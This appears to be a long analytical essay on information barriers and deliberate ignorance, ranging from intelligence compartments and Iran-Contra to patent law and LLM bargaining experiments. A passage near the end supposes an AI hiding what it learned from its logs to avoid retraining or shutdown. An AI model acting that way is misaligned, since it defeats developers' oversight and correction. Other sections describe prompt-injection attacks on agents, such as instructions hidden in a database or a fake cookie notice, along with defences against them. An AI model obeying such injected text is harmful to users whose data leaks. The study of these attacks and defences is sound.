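Accolade used a similar process to make games for Sega's Genesis console. Some of its staff studied Sega's code and wrote a manual, and programmers who hadn't seen the code used the manual to adapt the games.

The separation gives the company evidence about why two programs look alike. A programmer who has never seen the original can't have copied it, so any similarity must come from the task or from chance. NEC used this argument when Intel accused it of copying microcode, the low-level instructions in a processor. An engineer received the hardware but neither company's microcode, and wrote a version from scratch. Tech Monitor reported that NEC said the result was very similar to Intel's, while Intel saw significant differences. An engineer who knew Intel's version could not have provided this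 evidence, however honestly he worked. The judge later ruled that copyright protects microcode but that NEC had not infringed Intel's, according to Tech Monitor.

A clean room fails if the specification contains some of the original code, or if someone on the second team has seen that code. A clean room also doesn't excuse the first team. A trial court ruled against Accolade because its staff had copied Sega's code to study it, although an appeals court later reversed the decision.

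### Need to know

Intelligence services restrict secrets even among people they trust. Brewer and Nash describe the standard military model, which David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed. Every document has a secrecy level and one or more categories, such as a particular operation. Every officer has a clearance and a list of the categories they need to know. An officer may read a document only if their clearance is high enough and their list includes its categories. A new document must carry the categories of everything that went into it, so nobody can get around the rule by writing a summary.

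Such compartments let an intelligence service assure an informant or an allied government that few people could betray them, though outsiders usually can't check this. Compartments give little protection against people who are allowed to see the information. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, used the access his job gave him to sell Moscow the names of Soviet citizens who were spying for the United States.

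Compartments can also keep out people who turn out to need the information, because whoever draws up the access list has to guess in advance which facts will matter to whom. In the years after Ames's arrest, American officials strengthened another barrier, partly because of his case, and it kept out people who needed the information.

### The wall before September 11

In the United States, a special court approves surveillance of foreign spies and terrorists under a 1978 law. Judges interpreted the law to require that the surveillance be mainly for intelligence, so that prosecutors couldn't use it to avoid the stricter rules for criminal warrants. According to the 9/11 Commission, the Ames prosecution in 1994 raised concerns about this boundary because FBI agents had consulted prosecutors many times. Officials feared that a judge might find that the intelligence warrants had been misused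 and free Ames.

In July 1995, Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures for passing intelligence to prosecutors. The procedures required sharing and regulated how it was done, but in practice they became much stricter.

1. The Justice Department office that presented warrant requests to the court made itself the only channel to prosecutors. Reno's procedures didn't say this, but the office threatened to stop presenting the FBI's requests if it couldn't control the flow.
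2. An FBI leader warned agents that too much sharing could end a career. The procedures covered only agents and prosecutors, but agents came to believe that they couldn't share material from intelligence warrants with criminal investigators, even on their own squad.
3. That belief expanded to cover all intelligence, including information that had nothing to do with such warrants.
4. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, began to mark its reports on Osama bin Laden. Anyone who wanted to share them with criminal investigators needed permission first.

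*The System Was Blinking Red*, a later chapter of the Commission's report, describes the effects. On June 11, 2001, an FBI analyst, called "Jane" in the report, met agents in New York who were investigating the bombing of the USS Cole. She showed them photographs from a meeting in Malaysia, and she also had NSA reports that connected one of the men, Khalid al Mihdhar, to a suspected terrorist facility. The agents knew of that facility from an earlier case, but she didn't mention the connection because of the markings on the reports. A CIA analyst at the New York meeting knew that Mihdhar had an American visa and that an associate, Nawaf al Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. Nobody asked him what he knew, and he didn't volunteer it. Two days later Mihdhar received a new visa, and on July 4 he flew to New York.

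In late August, Jane and a colleague discovered that Mihdhar was in the country. Jane asked the New York office to find him but marked the request "Routine", which gave the office 30 days. One of the Cole investigators wanted to join the search. Jane told him that the wall prevented this and that he had to destroy his copy of the request. He replied angrily that "someday someone will die". The search went to a single agent who had never worked on a counterterrorism lead. He was still looking on September 11, when Mihdhar and Hazmi helped hijack a plane.

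The Commission concluded that the rules had not required any of this. The criminal investigators could have searched for Mihdhar as part of the Cole case, and the NSA had approved sharing its information with them. The harm came from people believing the rules on sharing information were stricter than they were, and from ordinary failures such as the 30-day deadline. The Commission thought even a better search would have needed luck to find the two men, but detaining them could have derailed the plot.

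The loss caused by a wall may go unnoticed on both sides, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1 percent of the people on a list are dangerous. A search costs 10 and prevents harm worth 100 if the person is dangerous, so it is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above 10 percent. Two agencies each hold a separate clue about the same man, and each clue is five times as likely to turn up for a dangerous person as for a harmless one. Either clue alone raises the probability to about 5 percent, so neither agency searches. Together they raise it to about 20 percent, and a search would be worth about 10 more than it costs. Neither agency may notice the loss, because its own clue alone made no difference to its decision.

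### An AI planner that never reads the mail

An AI agent that handles email and web pages can obey instructions that an attacker has written in them, such as "forward this file to the following address." Security researchers call this prompt injection. Like Ann with her coin, the agent can't rely on itself to ignore what it reads. CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates planning from reading. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose a user asks the agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague.

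1. A "privileged" language model sees the request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program to fetch the notes, have them summarised and send the result to the colleague.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the notes and writes the summary, but it can't use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It holds the summary without showing it to the privileged model, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and can block an action that would break a security policy.

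If an attacker has hidden an instruction in the notes, the summary may be wrong, but the instruction can't add a step to the program, because the planner set the steps before anything in the notes could influence it.

CaMeL's protection is strong, but agents using it complete fewer ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in a standard test but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while a design that let its planner respond to results as they arrived completed 59. *AgentSys* (2026) found that CaMeL cut success on ordinary tasks by more than half when used with a small model. Stronger models lose less. When Peters-Gill and colleagues gave CaMeL to teams of agents doing industrial maintenance tasks, success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

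The loss occurs partly because the planner has to write instructions for handling an answer without seeing it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance to get reasonable results. A blind planner does worst when the document contains the task, as when a user asks an assistant to do everything on a to-do list.

Security policies further reduce the number of tasks a system completes. With them switched on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), about half as many as a more permissive system. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, measured the effect of such checks within one design whose planner never sees any tool's output. Success fell from 53 to 29 percent, mostly because the checks rejected plans that used outside information in an important action, such as paying a bill, where the account number has to come from the bill.

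Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, applied the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes branches for everything that might appear, and about half of a typical plan never runs. The system kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models. It was still vulnerable to a subtler attack, in which a fake cookie notice causes the model that looks at the screen to choose a harmful branch that the planner had written for real notices.

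Information can also get around the barrier when several agents work together. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, one agent fetched job applicants' details from a database, a second summarised them, and a third was to email the summary to a colleague called Julie. All three used CaMeL. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database, and the summary carried it into the second agent's message to the third. The third agent's planner treated the whole message as a trusted request and also emailed the details to the attacker. Ben learned about Oil Company A in the same way, from a file he was allowed to read. The remedy is to bar agents from putting anything they got from a tool into their instructions to another agent. They have to send such data through a separate channel that the other agent's planner can't read. This resembles Brewer and Nash's rule for writing. It stopped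 every attack in the team's tests and lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average.

### Could one agent wall off knowledge from itself?

A trader who has heard about a takeover can't set the knowledge aside, so the firm has to give the decision to someone else. An AI developer can give the decision to another run of the same model. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) describes a web-browsing agent that looks at a page one element at a time. For each button, price or advertisement, the model decides whether the task needs that element and what to do with it. An advertisement containing an instruction to click a certain button can affect the decision about the advertisement, but not the one about the button.

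Such an agent can also keep track of a piece of information without reading its contents. In Girrens and Wang's design, a user might ask for an invoice on Monday and say "pay it" on Tuesday. The planner receives a label showing that there is an invoice, and the software fills in the details when the plan runs. When a later task needed an earlier result, the system retrieved it 95 percent of the time without the security checks and 90 percent with them.

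An agent can't inspect a fact to decide whether it should know it, because inspecting the fact reveals it. The agent therefore needs a separate gatekeeper or a rule written in advance to determine which information gets through. In *PlanTwin* (2026), a powerful model in the cloud plans from a cleaned-up description of the user's files, and trusted software on the user's side decides what goes into the description and checks each plan. Such software won't reveal a secret in casual conversation, as a person might, but it may block something important that nobody foresaw, as the markings on the NSA's reports did.

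The wall has to block recommendations as well as documents. If one copy of an AI reads the agency's report and tells another copy only "invest in E", the second copy has learned everything in the report that mattered to the bid.

Knowledge that a model acquired in training is harder to separate. Anderson (2026), in *SEC Virtu Deal Previews Risks Of Nonpublic Info In AI Models*, asks what happens when inside information is stored in a model instead of a data room. If a firm trained a single model on both its clients' secrets and its trading records, it couldn't restrict the secrets to one part of the model, because the network has no separate part for trading. The firm would have to keep the secrets out of training and show them only to the copies that give advice.

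### Would rivals believe in the wall?

Courts and regulators may accept reasonable procedures as evidence that information has been kept separate, but people who stand to lose money are more sceptical. Haselmann and colleagues find that when a bank privately trades shares in a company it lends to, its trading partners adjust their prices to protect themselves. They seem to expect the bank's traders to know something about the company that they don't.

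The large company in the procurement auction would have similar doubts. The wall can be imperfect, because the large company bids high unless it thinks a leak is fairly likely. But the small company gains from a secret leak, so the large company has reason to suspect that any weak point in the wall is deliberate.

An information wall inside an AI could be easier to inspect than one inside a bank, because an auditor can read the software that enforces it. The auditor would still have to confirm that this software controlled the flow of information and that nothing bypassed it.

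### What the whole still collects

None of these barriers requires the system as a whole to collect less information. The bank still hears about every takeover its clients plan, and clients may tell it more because they trust the wall. Brewer and Nash's minimum number of analysts is the smallest number that still leaves someone allowed to read each file. In CaMeL, the quarantined model reads the notes that the planner can't.

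A barrier can reduce later searches, because people who lack a fact don't know what to look for next. The New York agents would have wanted to learn much more about Mihdhar if they had known about his connection to the facility. A planner that can't read a document can't follow up on anything surprising in it, unless it wrote a step for that beforehand. An agent that wanted to know as much as possible would try to reduce these losses by lowering the barrier as soon as the reason for it had passed.

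## How do states and companies combine deniability with mass information gathering?

A bank keeps news of a takeover from its traders so that they can't trade on it. Governments and companies sometimes keep a fact from their own leaders so that, if it comes out, the leaders can truthfully say they didn't know. This is a form of plausible deniability, an arrangement that lets a person or body credibly deny knowing of an act. Some of the organisations best known for using it are also among the world's largest collectors of information.

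### Covert action

In June 1948, the US National Security Council's directive NSC 10/2 put the CIA in charge of covert operations abroad and required the agency to plan them so that, if one came to light, the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility". According to the State Department's *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs*, the directive covered propaganda, sabotage and help for resistance movements, but not espionage. The deniability rule therefore didn't apply to gathering information about other countries.

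NSC 10/2 required the CIA to keep outsiders from tracing covert operations to Washington, but it didn't require anyone inside the government to be ignorant of them. In 1975 the Church Committee, a U.S. Senate inquiry into the intelligence services, found that officials had extended this deniability to hide decisions by the President and his senior staff. It also found that subordinates were not fully informing their superiors, so that the superiors could deny knowing. A small committee called the Special Group considered covert operations so that the President didn't have to. The State Department cites an estimate that even this group and its successors individually examined only about 14 percent of several thousand CIA projects.

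The Church Committee's evidence about the Congo illustrates how a President's wishes could become impossible to establish.

1. On August 18, 1960, President Eisenhower expressed strong concern to the National Security Council about Patrice Lumumba, the prime minister of the newly independent country, who seemed to be moving toward the Soviet Union.
2. A week later, a presidential adviser told the Special Group that "very straightforward action" was necessary. The group decided not to rule out anything that might help in "getting rid of Lumumba".
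3. The next day, the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, cabled an officer in the Congo that Lumumba's "removal" was "an urgent and prime objective".
4. The CIA then sent poison to the Congo. There is no evidence that anyone used it. Congolese rivals killed Lumumba in early 1961, apparently without American involvement.

The committee thought Dulles had probably taken Eisenhower's remarks as permission to kill Lumumba, but some former officials testified that the President had not meant that. Even after hearing more than 75 witnesses, the committee could not find that any President had authorised the assassination plots it studied. A clear order to kill a foreign leader was worth avoiding because it would have brought diplomatic and political blame on the President himself.

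Meanwhile, the CIA's officers in the Congo were finding out who else wanted Lumumba dead. They reported that his opponents had taken an assassination plan to the country's president, Joseph Kasavubu, and that he had rejected it. The CIA's cables show Kasavubu's position more clearly than Eisenhower's.

A leader who relies on this kind of deniability loses some control. The Church Committee warned that an experienced covert operator could take urgent words to mean killing when no one else would. A President might miss a hint about an operation he would have stopped, or give a hint that his staff took too far.

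### Iran-Contra

In the mid-1980s, members of President Reagan's staff secretly sold missiles to Iran and used some of the proceeds to support the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, although Congress had restricted aid to them. John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, testified to congressional committees in July 1987 that he had deliberately not asked the President about this use of the money. In a transcript published by Brown University, he explains that he wanted to "provide some future deniability for the President if it ever leaked out". He was sure Reagan would have approved, but he knew the decision would be controversial and could damage a President associated with it. When the committees' lawyer asked whether Reagan should have had the choice, Poindexter replied that the thought hadn't crossed his mind.

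Beth decided for herself not to see Adam's demand, whereas Poindexter, by this account, made that kind of decision for Reagan. Poindexter and his aide Oliver North knew about the money all along, so Reagan's ignorance, like a need-to-know compartment, depended on somebody else's knowledge. According to Brown University's *The Majority Report*, the congressional committees concluded that a small group of officials saw others' knowledge of their actions within the government "as a threat to their objectives". The officials also kept the facts from the Secretary of State and Congress, neither of whom had asked for protection.

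Some people didn't believe Poindexter. Time's *The Admiral Takes the Hit* quotes a committee staffer who thought it made no sense for Poindexter to risk the presidency on decisions he wouldn't trouble the President with, and it reports speculation that he was taking the blame for others. His defence at his 1990 trial for obstructing and lying to Congress was also hard to reconcile with his earlier testimony. The Independent Counsel's *United States v. John M. Poindexter* recounts that he tried to persuade the jury that Reagan had approved his actions. The jury convicted him, but an appeals court overturned the convictions because Congress had given him immunity for his testimony and prosecutors could not use it against him. We can learn little from the affair about what Reagan knew, but it does suggest why an adviser might want a President not to know.

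Poindexter also tried to destroy evidence of what people had known. He destroyed the only signed copy of a document meant to retroactively authorise the CIA's part in an earlier missile shipment, and he and North deleted 5,748 computer messages. But the White House routinely kept backup tapes, and the Independent Counsel used copies of the messages at both men's trials. False claims of ignorance are easier to disprove when an organisation records so much about itself.

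In 1987 Reagan issued a directive that required the President to approve covert actions in writing and banned approvals after the fact, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). The current law, in the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, requires the President to determine in a "finding" that a covert action is necessary. The finding must be in writing except in an emergency. Another section of the U.S. Code forbids spending money on a covert action until the President has issued a finding. An adviser who tries to protect the President by keeping him ignorant of a covert action now makes that action unlawful.

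### The intelligence budget

The United States pays for intelligence through two programmes. The National Intelligence Program covers the whole CIA and the strategic work of agencies such as the NSA, while the Military Intelligence Program covers work for the armed forces' own needs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

| Programme | Latest published appropriation | Request for fiscal year 2027 |
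|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Program | $73.3 billion (2025) | $81.9 billion |
| Military Intelligence Program | $30.9 billion (2026) | $50.0 billion |

The figures in the first row come from two releases by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025) and *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). The military appropriation comes from Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026), which relays an official release, and the military request comes from the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*. The two requests total $131.9 billion, and the military request is over 60 percent higher than the 2026 military appropriation.

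These totals only roughly measure spending on collection, such as satellites and intercepts, because they also include analysis and the CIA's covert actions, and the government keeps the breakdown secret. Still, after several decades of keeping certain facts from certain people, the government is asking for more money to gather information.

### A drug trial and a headset

Taneva and Wiseman use a simplified account of the antibiotic Ketek as an example of deniability in business. In their account, executives and regulators refused to learn the detailed results of ongoing clinical trials so that, if an unsafe drug reached the market, they could deny having known.

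Its maker, Aventis, which later became part of Sanofi-Aventis, ran a safety trial with about 24,000 patients in 2001 and 2002. One of the busiest doctors in the trial, Anne Kirkman-Campbell of Alabama, made up patient data and later went to prison for it. Ann Marie Cisneros, who had inspected the doctor's clinic for a research contractor, told a House subcommittee in 2008 that she, her employer and Aventis had all known about the fraud. Aventis said that it hadn't known until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) investigated. The FDA's managers presented the trial to a panel of outside advisers in January 2003 without telling them about the problems. The panel recommended approval, and the FDA approved the drug in 2004. After reports of liver failure, the agency withdrew approval for most uses in 2007.

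If Cisneros is right, Aventis only pretended not to know, and its case resembles Poindexter's deleted messages more than Beth's refusal to look. The advisers really were ignorant, but other people had kept them ignorant. Aventis had reason to avoid knowing that some of its data were false, because a company that knowingly relies on false data may lose a drug's approval and face prosecution. It was avoiding, or denying, one fact about a trial it had set up to collect data on thousands of people. Drug companies also have an innocent reason not to look at results early. They often keep interim results from their own staff and let an independent committee watch for danger, because people who know which treatment is doing better may run the rest of the trial differently. An executive who hasn't seen the results of a running trial may be protecting the trial, himself, or both.

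Meta allegedly discouraged its own researchers from finding out about harm to young people. In September 2025, the Washington Post reported that current and former employees had given Congress documents about research on children in Meta's virtual reality. The employees said the company's lawyers began to screen such research after Frances Haugen, an earlier whistleblower, leaked internal studies of Instagram in 2021, and that the lawyers had edited or blocked studies to establish plausible deniability about such harm. In one case, a teenager in Germany told researchers that strangers had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under ten, in virtual reality. Jason Sattizahn, one of the researchers, said a superior had ordered the team to delete the recording and notes of that claim.

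Here, the company's leaders would be the ones avoiding knowledge of how many children under 13 used the headsets and what happened to them. A US children's privacy law helps explain why they might not want to know. If a website or app isn't aimed at children, the law's main duties apply only once the company has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting a child's personal information. It must then notify the parents and get their consent.

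Meta called the employees' account a false narrative built from a few examples. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. It also said privacy rules require a company to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. That is a fair description of the rules, and it makes the German episode harder to interpret, because the same deletion could both protect a child's privacy and remove evidence. The number of studies is less informative unless we know which proposals the lawyers turned down.

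In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams in Washington, D.C., ruled that Meta couldn't use attorney-client privilege to withhold certain messages about its research on teenagers. She found reason to think that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or remove findings to limit liability. Meta described the messages as routine legal discussions and said that no one had deleted any findings. The ruling was about evidence in a lawsuit over Facebook and Instagram and didn't decide whether Meta had suppressed research on virtual reality.

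Whatever the truth about the headsets, Meta was still gathering information on a large scale. More than three billion people use its services every day, and it earns nearly all its money from advertising that relies on detailed data about them. But if the employees are right, the avoidance went beyond a single fact and affected how researchers chose their questions across a whole subject, much as the FBI's fear of breaking the rules on sharing intelligence led it to share much less than those rules allowed.

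### Engineers who don't read patents

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, in exchange for publishing how it works. Yet many engineers avoid reading patents because their lawyers advise against it. In *Ignoring Patents*, the law professor Mark Lemley (2008) explains that companies don't want to become deliberate infringers because an engineer knew about a patent. US courts can award up to three times the ordinary damages, generally only for deliberate or similarly serious infringement. An engineer who has never heard of a patent can still infringe it, but the company is less likely to pay triple damages.

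Some companies keep patents away from the engineers who design their products, so that the engineers won't know if a particular patent covers a design. The same companies read scientific papers, take competitors' products apart and study their customers. Many also pay lawyers to search earlier patents before filing their own applications. The policy restricts only patents, so engineers can often learn the same technique from another source.

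### Wilful blindness

In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered how far such avoidance can go. SEB, a French company, had patented a deep fryer with a cool outer surface. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company owned by Global-Tech, wanted to make a fryer for an American brand. It bought one of SEB's fryers in Hong Kong, where the product carried no American patent number, and copied everything but the cosmetic features. It then asked a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any US patents, without mentioning that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and told Pentalpha that its fryer did not infringe.

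Pentalpha's president, John Sham, held several US patents and knew that goods made for other markets often lack American patent numbers. He also testified that the company had done market research and gathered as much information as it could. The Court could think of no reason for keeping the copying from the lawyer except "to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability". It held that Pentalpha's wilful blindness counted as knowledge, which made the company liable for leading its American customers to infringe the patent.

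1. The person believed there was a high probability that the fact existed.
2. The person took deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

Neither carelessness nor knowingly running a risk is enough to count as wilful blindness. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented because he thought wilful blindness isn't knowledge, and that judges shouldn't widen a law by treating it as knowledge.

An example with invented numbers shows how the rule reduces the gain from not looking. Suppose a company thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a rival's patent covers its new product, in which case the rival will sue. Damages would be 10 million for ordinary infringement and 30 million for deliberate infringement. If the company looks and finds the patent, it can redesign the product for 15 million.

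- If the company doesn't look, it expects to pay 0.8 × 10 = 8 million.
- If it looks, it expects to spend 0.8 × 15 = 12 million on redesign. Not looking therefore saves it 4 million.
- If there is a probability w that a court will treat its avoidance as knowledge, not looking costs 0.8 × (10 + 20w), or 8 + 16w million. This is more than 12 million once w is above 25 percent, and the company does better to look.

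If a redesign cost only 4 million, looking would cost 3.2 million on average, and the company would look even without the rule. Not knowing saves the company money only when it would struggle to make good use of what it found.

The first of the Court's two conditions applies only to people who already suspect something, which gives them a reason to avoid forming suspicions. Sham knew which fryer he had copied, but an engineer who never reads patents has no particular patent in mind. A company may therefore be safer with a general ban on reading patents than with a refusal to read one that worries it. Liability can thus lead people to avoid a whole class of documents rather than only isolated facts.

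Courts have begun to deal with this, but inconsistently. In *Motiva v. HTC* (2019), a federal judge in Texas let a patent owner argue that a policy of never reviewing other people's patents was itself wilful blindness. Other judges have wanted evidence that the company suspected something about the particular patent. Similar arguments could arise over the headsets. Cayce Savage, another former Meta researcher, told the Senate that anyone who used the company's virtual reality products would find it obvious that young children were present. If so, not counting them would give the company little protection under a rule like the Supreme Court's.

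### How far does the comparison reach?

The American government and Meta gather information on a vast scale despite having reasons not to know certain things, so by analogy a capable AI might do the same. At most, these cases show that an organisation can have such reasons and still gather information on that scale. They aren't a random sample, so they don't show how often deniability reduces what an organisation learns overall.

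These examples all became known, and organisations that collect more may be more likely to get caught because they leave more records. Suppose half of all organisations that practise deniability are heavy collectors, and that 20 percent of these are exposed, compared with 5 percent of the rest. Heavy collectors would make up 80 percent of the known cases. A company that avoided learning about its products so thoroughly that it had no files to leak might never appear in this list. The intelligence services are an especially favourable example because Congress funds them to find things out.

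Organisations can also divide knowledge among their members more easily than a single agent can divide it within itself. Reagan could be ignorant because Poindexter had the information. An AI could divide knowledge among copies of itself, but it would then face the problem the Church Committee described. A copy that acted on vague instructions and kept the details from the others might do something they would have stopped. An AI that cared strongly about its goal would have reason to dislike that arrangement, even if it made blame harder to assign.

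The largest difference for an AI is liability. Companies pay patent damages and lose drug approvals, and politicians are hurt by scandals. An AI has no money of its own to lose in a lawsuit and no election to fight, so most of the reasons in these cases wouldn't apply to it directly. They could still affect it through its developer or the company that uses it. The law generally treats what an employee learns on the job as something the employer knows. If courts took the same view of AI systems, a company that forbids its engineers to read patents might forbid its AI to read them too.

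That ban could come too late, because the AI may already have been trained on patents. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, found that Google's patent site had contributed more text than any other website to C4, a collection that developers have used to train language models. A company could try to leave patents out of the training data, but it would lose a lot of technical knowledge. That would also be the company's choice, since an AI that only wanted to design a good product would have no reason of its own to avoid learning what patents say.

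An AI might have a reason to avoid knowing certain things if its developer retrained or shut down systems found to know them. It could avoid learning them, but it could often do better by learning them and hiding that it had, as Aventis allegedly did, provided it could keep them out of its logs. Penalizing knowledge would then reduce what the developer could see more than it reduced what the AI learned.

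An AI's developer may have a stronger motive for deniability than the AI does. If proof that a product was dangerous would expose the developer to lawsuits, it might choose not to run the test that would provide it. The developer would then be in the position that Meta's former employees describe, and its AI could go on gathering information as before.

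## What do current AI systems do with information and with its absence?

Language models have begun to negotiate on people's behalf. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun et al., 2026) describes a week in December 2025 when AI agents representing about seventy Anthropic employees closed 186 deals. Researchers can therefore test whether such agents gain or lose by knowing more.

### Haggling over rice and soap

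Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five language models bargain with copies of themselves over cheap goods.

1. Each agent has a limit price, which is the most the buyer will pay or the least the seller will accept. The buyer's limit is always higher, so there is always a price that benefits both. The gap between the limits is the surplus.
2. In each of up to six rounds, both agents name a price at the same time and send a short message.
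3. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two. If they never agree, both get nothing.

Either both agents knew each other's limit, only one did, or neither did. An agent that didn't know the other's limit knew the range it came from. Each model played 80 bargains in each condition. Standard theory predicts that an informed agent will take most of the surplus from an uninformed one, but the uninformed agent got more than half in all five models.

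| Model | Buyer's share, both informed | Buyer's share, only seller informed | Seller's share, both informed | Seller's share, only buyer informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 48% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 44% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 46% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 50% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 43% | 64% |

Miceli-Barone and colleagues found two reasons in the offers. The first is that uninformed agents opened more aggressively. Suppose the seller's limit for a kilogram of rice is $1.60 and the buyer's is $2.40. If both know this, a typical buyer opens at about $1.70. A buyer who knows only that the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10 typically opens at about $1.38, which the seller can't accept. About two-thirds of uninformed agents' opening offers went past the other side's limit, compared with 5 to 7 percent when both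 sides were informed. The uninformed agents then conceded more than usual, but their opening offers were so extreme that they generally still finished ahead.

The other reason is that informed agents conceded more when they faced uninformed ones. Compared with bargains in which both sides were informed, sellers' last offers gave up an extra 13 percent of the surplus and buyers' gave up an extra 21 percent. They conceded more even though a judge model rated their messages as generally misleading. One Claude seller with a limit of $1.29, for example, asked for $1.95 and called it a fair price. The messages explain only part of the uninformed agents' advantage. When GPT-5.2 bargained without messages, the uninformed buyer kept about half of its advantage and the uninformed seller kept most of it.

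The researchers told an informed agent in its prompt that the other side didn't know its limit. This met one of Beth's conditions, since the informed side knew about the other's ignorance. They didn't tell the uninformed agent whether the other side was informed. But the uninformed agent hadn't chosen to be ignorant, because the researchers had left a number out of its prompt.

All five models got a smaller share of the surplus when they alone knew the other side's limit than when neither side knew the other's. The drop was 15 to 19 percentage points for sellers and 6 to 21 for buyers. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller, for example, got 47 percent when neither side knew and 29 percent when it alone knew. The buyer didn't know the seller's limit in either case, and the seller knew this, so the buyer's ignorance can't explain the drop.

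Neyman argued that a rational player can't lose by learning something if the other players' information stays the same. Here the buyer's information was nearly the same in both cases, except that only one of the prompts included the fact that the seller was ignorant. The informed agents therefore seem to have lost mainly because of how they used their knowledge.

### Understanding the other side without using it

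*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) reports a similar weakness in negotiations over a car. Two copies of Qwen3-235B had to agree on ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. Some agents received a list of the other side's priorities, with advice to use them as leverage and never to concede anything without getting something in return. Each condition had 100 negotiations.

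The scores range from 0 (an agent's walk-away point) to 1 (its ideal deal). When only the seller had the list, the seller's average fell from 0.45 to 0.40 and the buyer's rose from 0.65 to 0.72. The seller's loss could be due to chance, and it was smaller when the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. But the seller didn't gain from the list with either model.

The agents understood what they had read, and by the middle of a negotiation, informed buyers were more than 70 percent accurate about the seller's main priorities. Sellers also noticed what buyers wanted, but tended to offer it without getting anything in return. When the two sides wanted different options, such as interiors, buyers got their choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases, and sellers who conceded on the model or interior didn't get a noticeably higher price. The final price depended much more on the opening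 price than on how much either side cared about price.

Cosentino and colleagues then made both agents write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13 to 20 percent, and the agreements were no more efficient.

### Commitment, weakness or fairness?

The uninformed agents' success could be a true commitment effect of the kind Schelling described, in which the informed side gives way because it knows the other side can't adjust to the facts. There is a little evidence for this. Informed agents' opening offers were softer by 6 to 8 percent of the surplus when the other side was ignorant. They made these offers before seeing any move, so they weren't reacting to a tough opponent. The only relevant change in their prompts was the statement about the other side's ignorance.

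But this effect is small, and the uninformed agents weren't committed to anything, since they retreated far from their first offers. An informed buyer could also have opened at $1.38, because a buyer who knows that the seller's limit is $1.60 can still bid as if it didn't.

A habit of fairness could also explain why the two sides split the surplus almost evenly when both were informed, but not why a seller that knew both limits settled for 29 percent.

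Erdogan and colleagues provide further evidence against fairness from ten models, including newer ones such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In their bargaining game, agents take turns sending a limited number of messages, and each agreement is scored from 0, when one side gets everything, to 1 for an even split. When both sides were informed and could exchange six messages, Claude Opus 5.5's agreements averaged 0.92. With two messages, where one agent makes an offer and the other can only accept or reject it, the average fell to 0.24, equivalent to a split of about 94 to 6. An agent that cared much about fairness would have offered an even split in both versions.

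The results best fit the explanation that AI agents are weak at using what they know. This explains why an agent can lose by learning something its opponent doesn't know it has learned, and why accurate beliefs about a car buyer didn't help the seller.

### What would remain in more capable agents?

Training can reduce this weakness. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, with its share of the surplus as the reward. Before training, this model didn't show the reversal, and its sellers got the larger share no matter who was informed. The table gives the average share that buyers got in completed deals with an untrained seller.

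| What the seller knows | Buyer | Buyer doesn't know the seller's limit | Buyer knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not the buyer's limit | Untrained | 34% | 31% |
| Not the buyer's limit | Trained | 48% | 65% |
| The buyer's limit | Untrained | 39% | 44% |
| The buyer's limit | Trained | 53% | 74% |

Knowing the seller's limit was worth little to the untrained buyer but a lot to the trained one. Practice explains some of this, because the buyer trained only in bargains where it was informed and the seller wasn't. But training also made the knowledge more valuable when both sides were informed, a situation the buyer hadn't trained in. A second training method gave similar results.

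Training also had drawbacks. Trained buyers and sellers became less honest, by the judge's ratings. Trained sellers took nearly the whole surplus in the deals they made, whether or not they knew the buyer's limit. With one method, the average price was above what the buyer should have been willing to pay. A single model trained to play both roles against itself closed fewer deals, and the two sides' total gains fell.

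More capable models may still have this weakness without such training. Buyers gained more from ignorance with Claude Sonnet 4.6 than with the small Qwen3.5-9B. Newer models do use knowledge when the calculation is simple. In Erdogan and colleagues' two-message game, a seller that moves first and knows the buyer's limit only has to ask for slightly less. All ten models earned more as sellers with this knowledge than when both sides knew only that a deal was possible. When the buyer moved first, the seller had no offer to make, and nine of the ten models earned the same or less with this knowledge.

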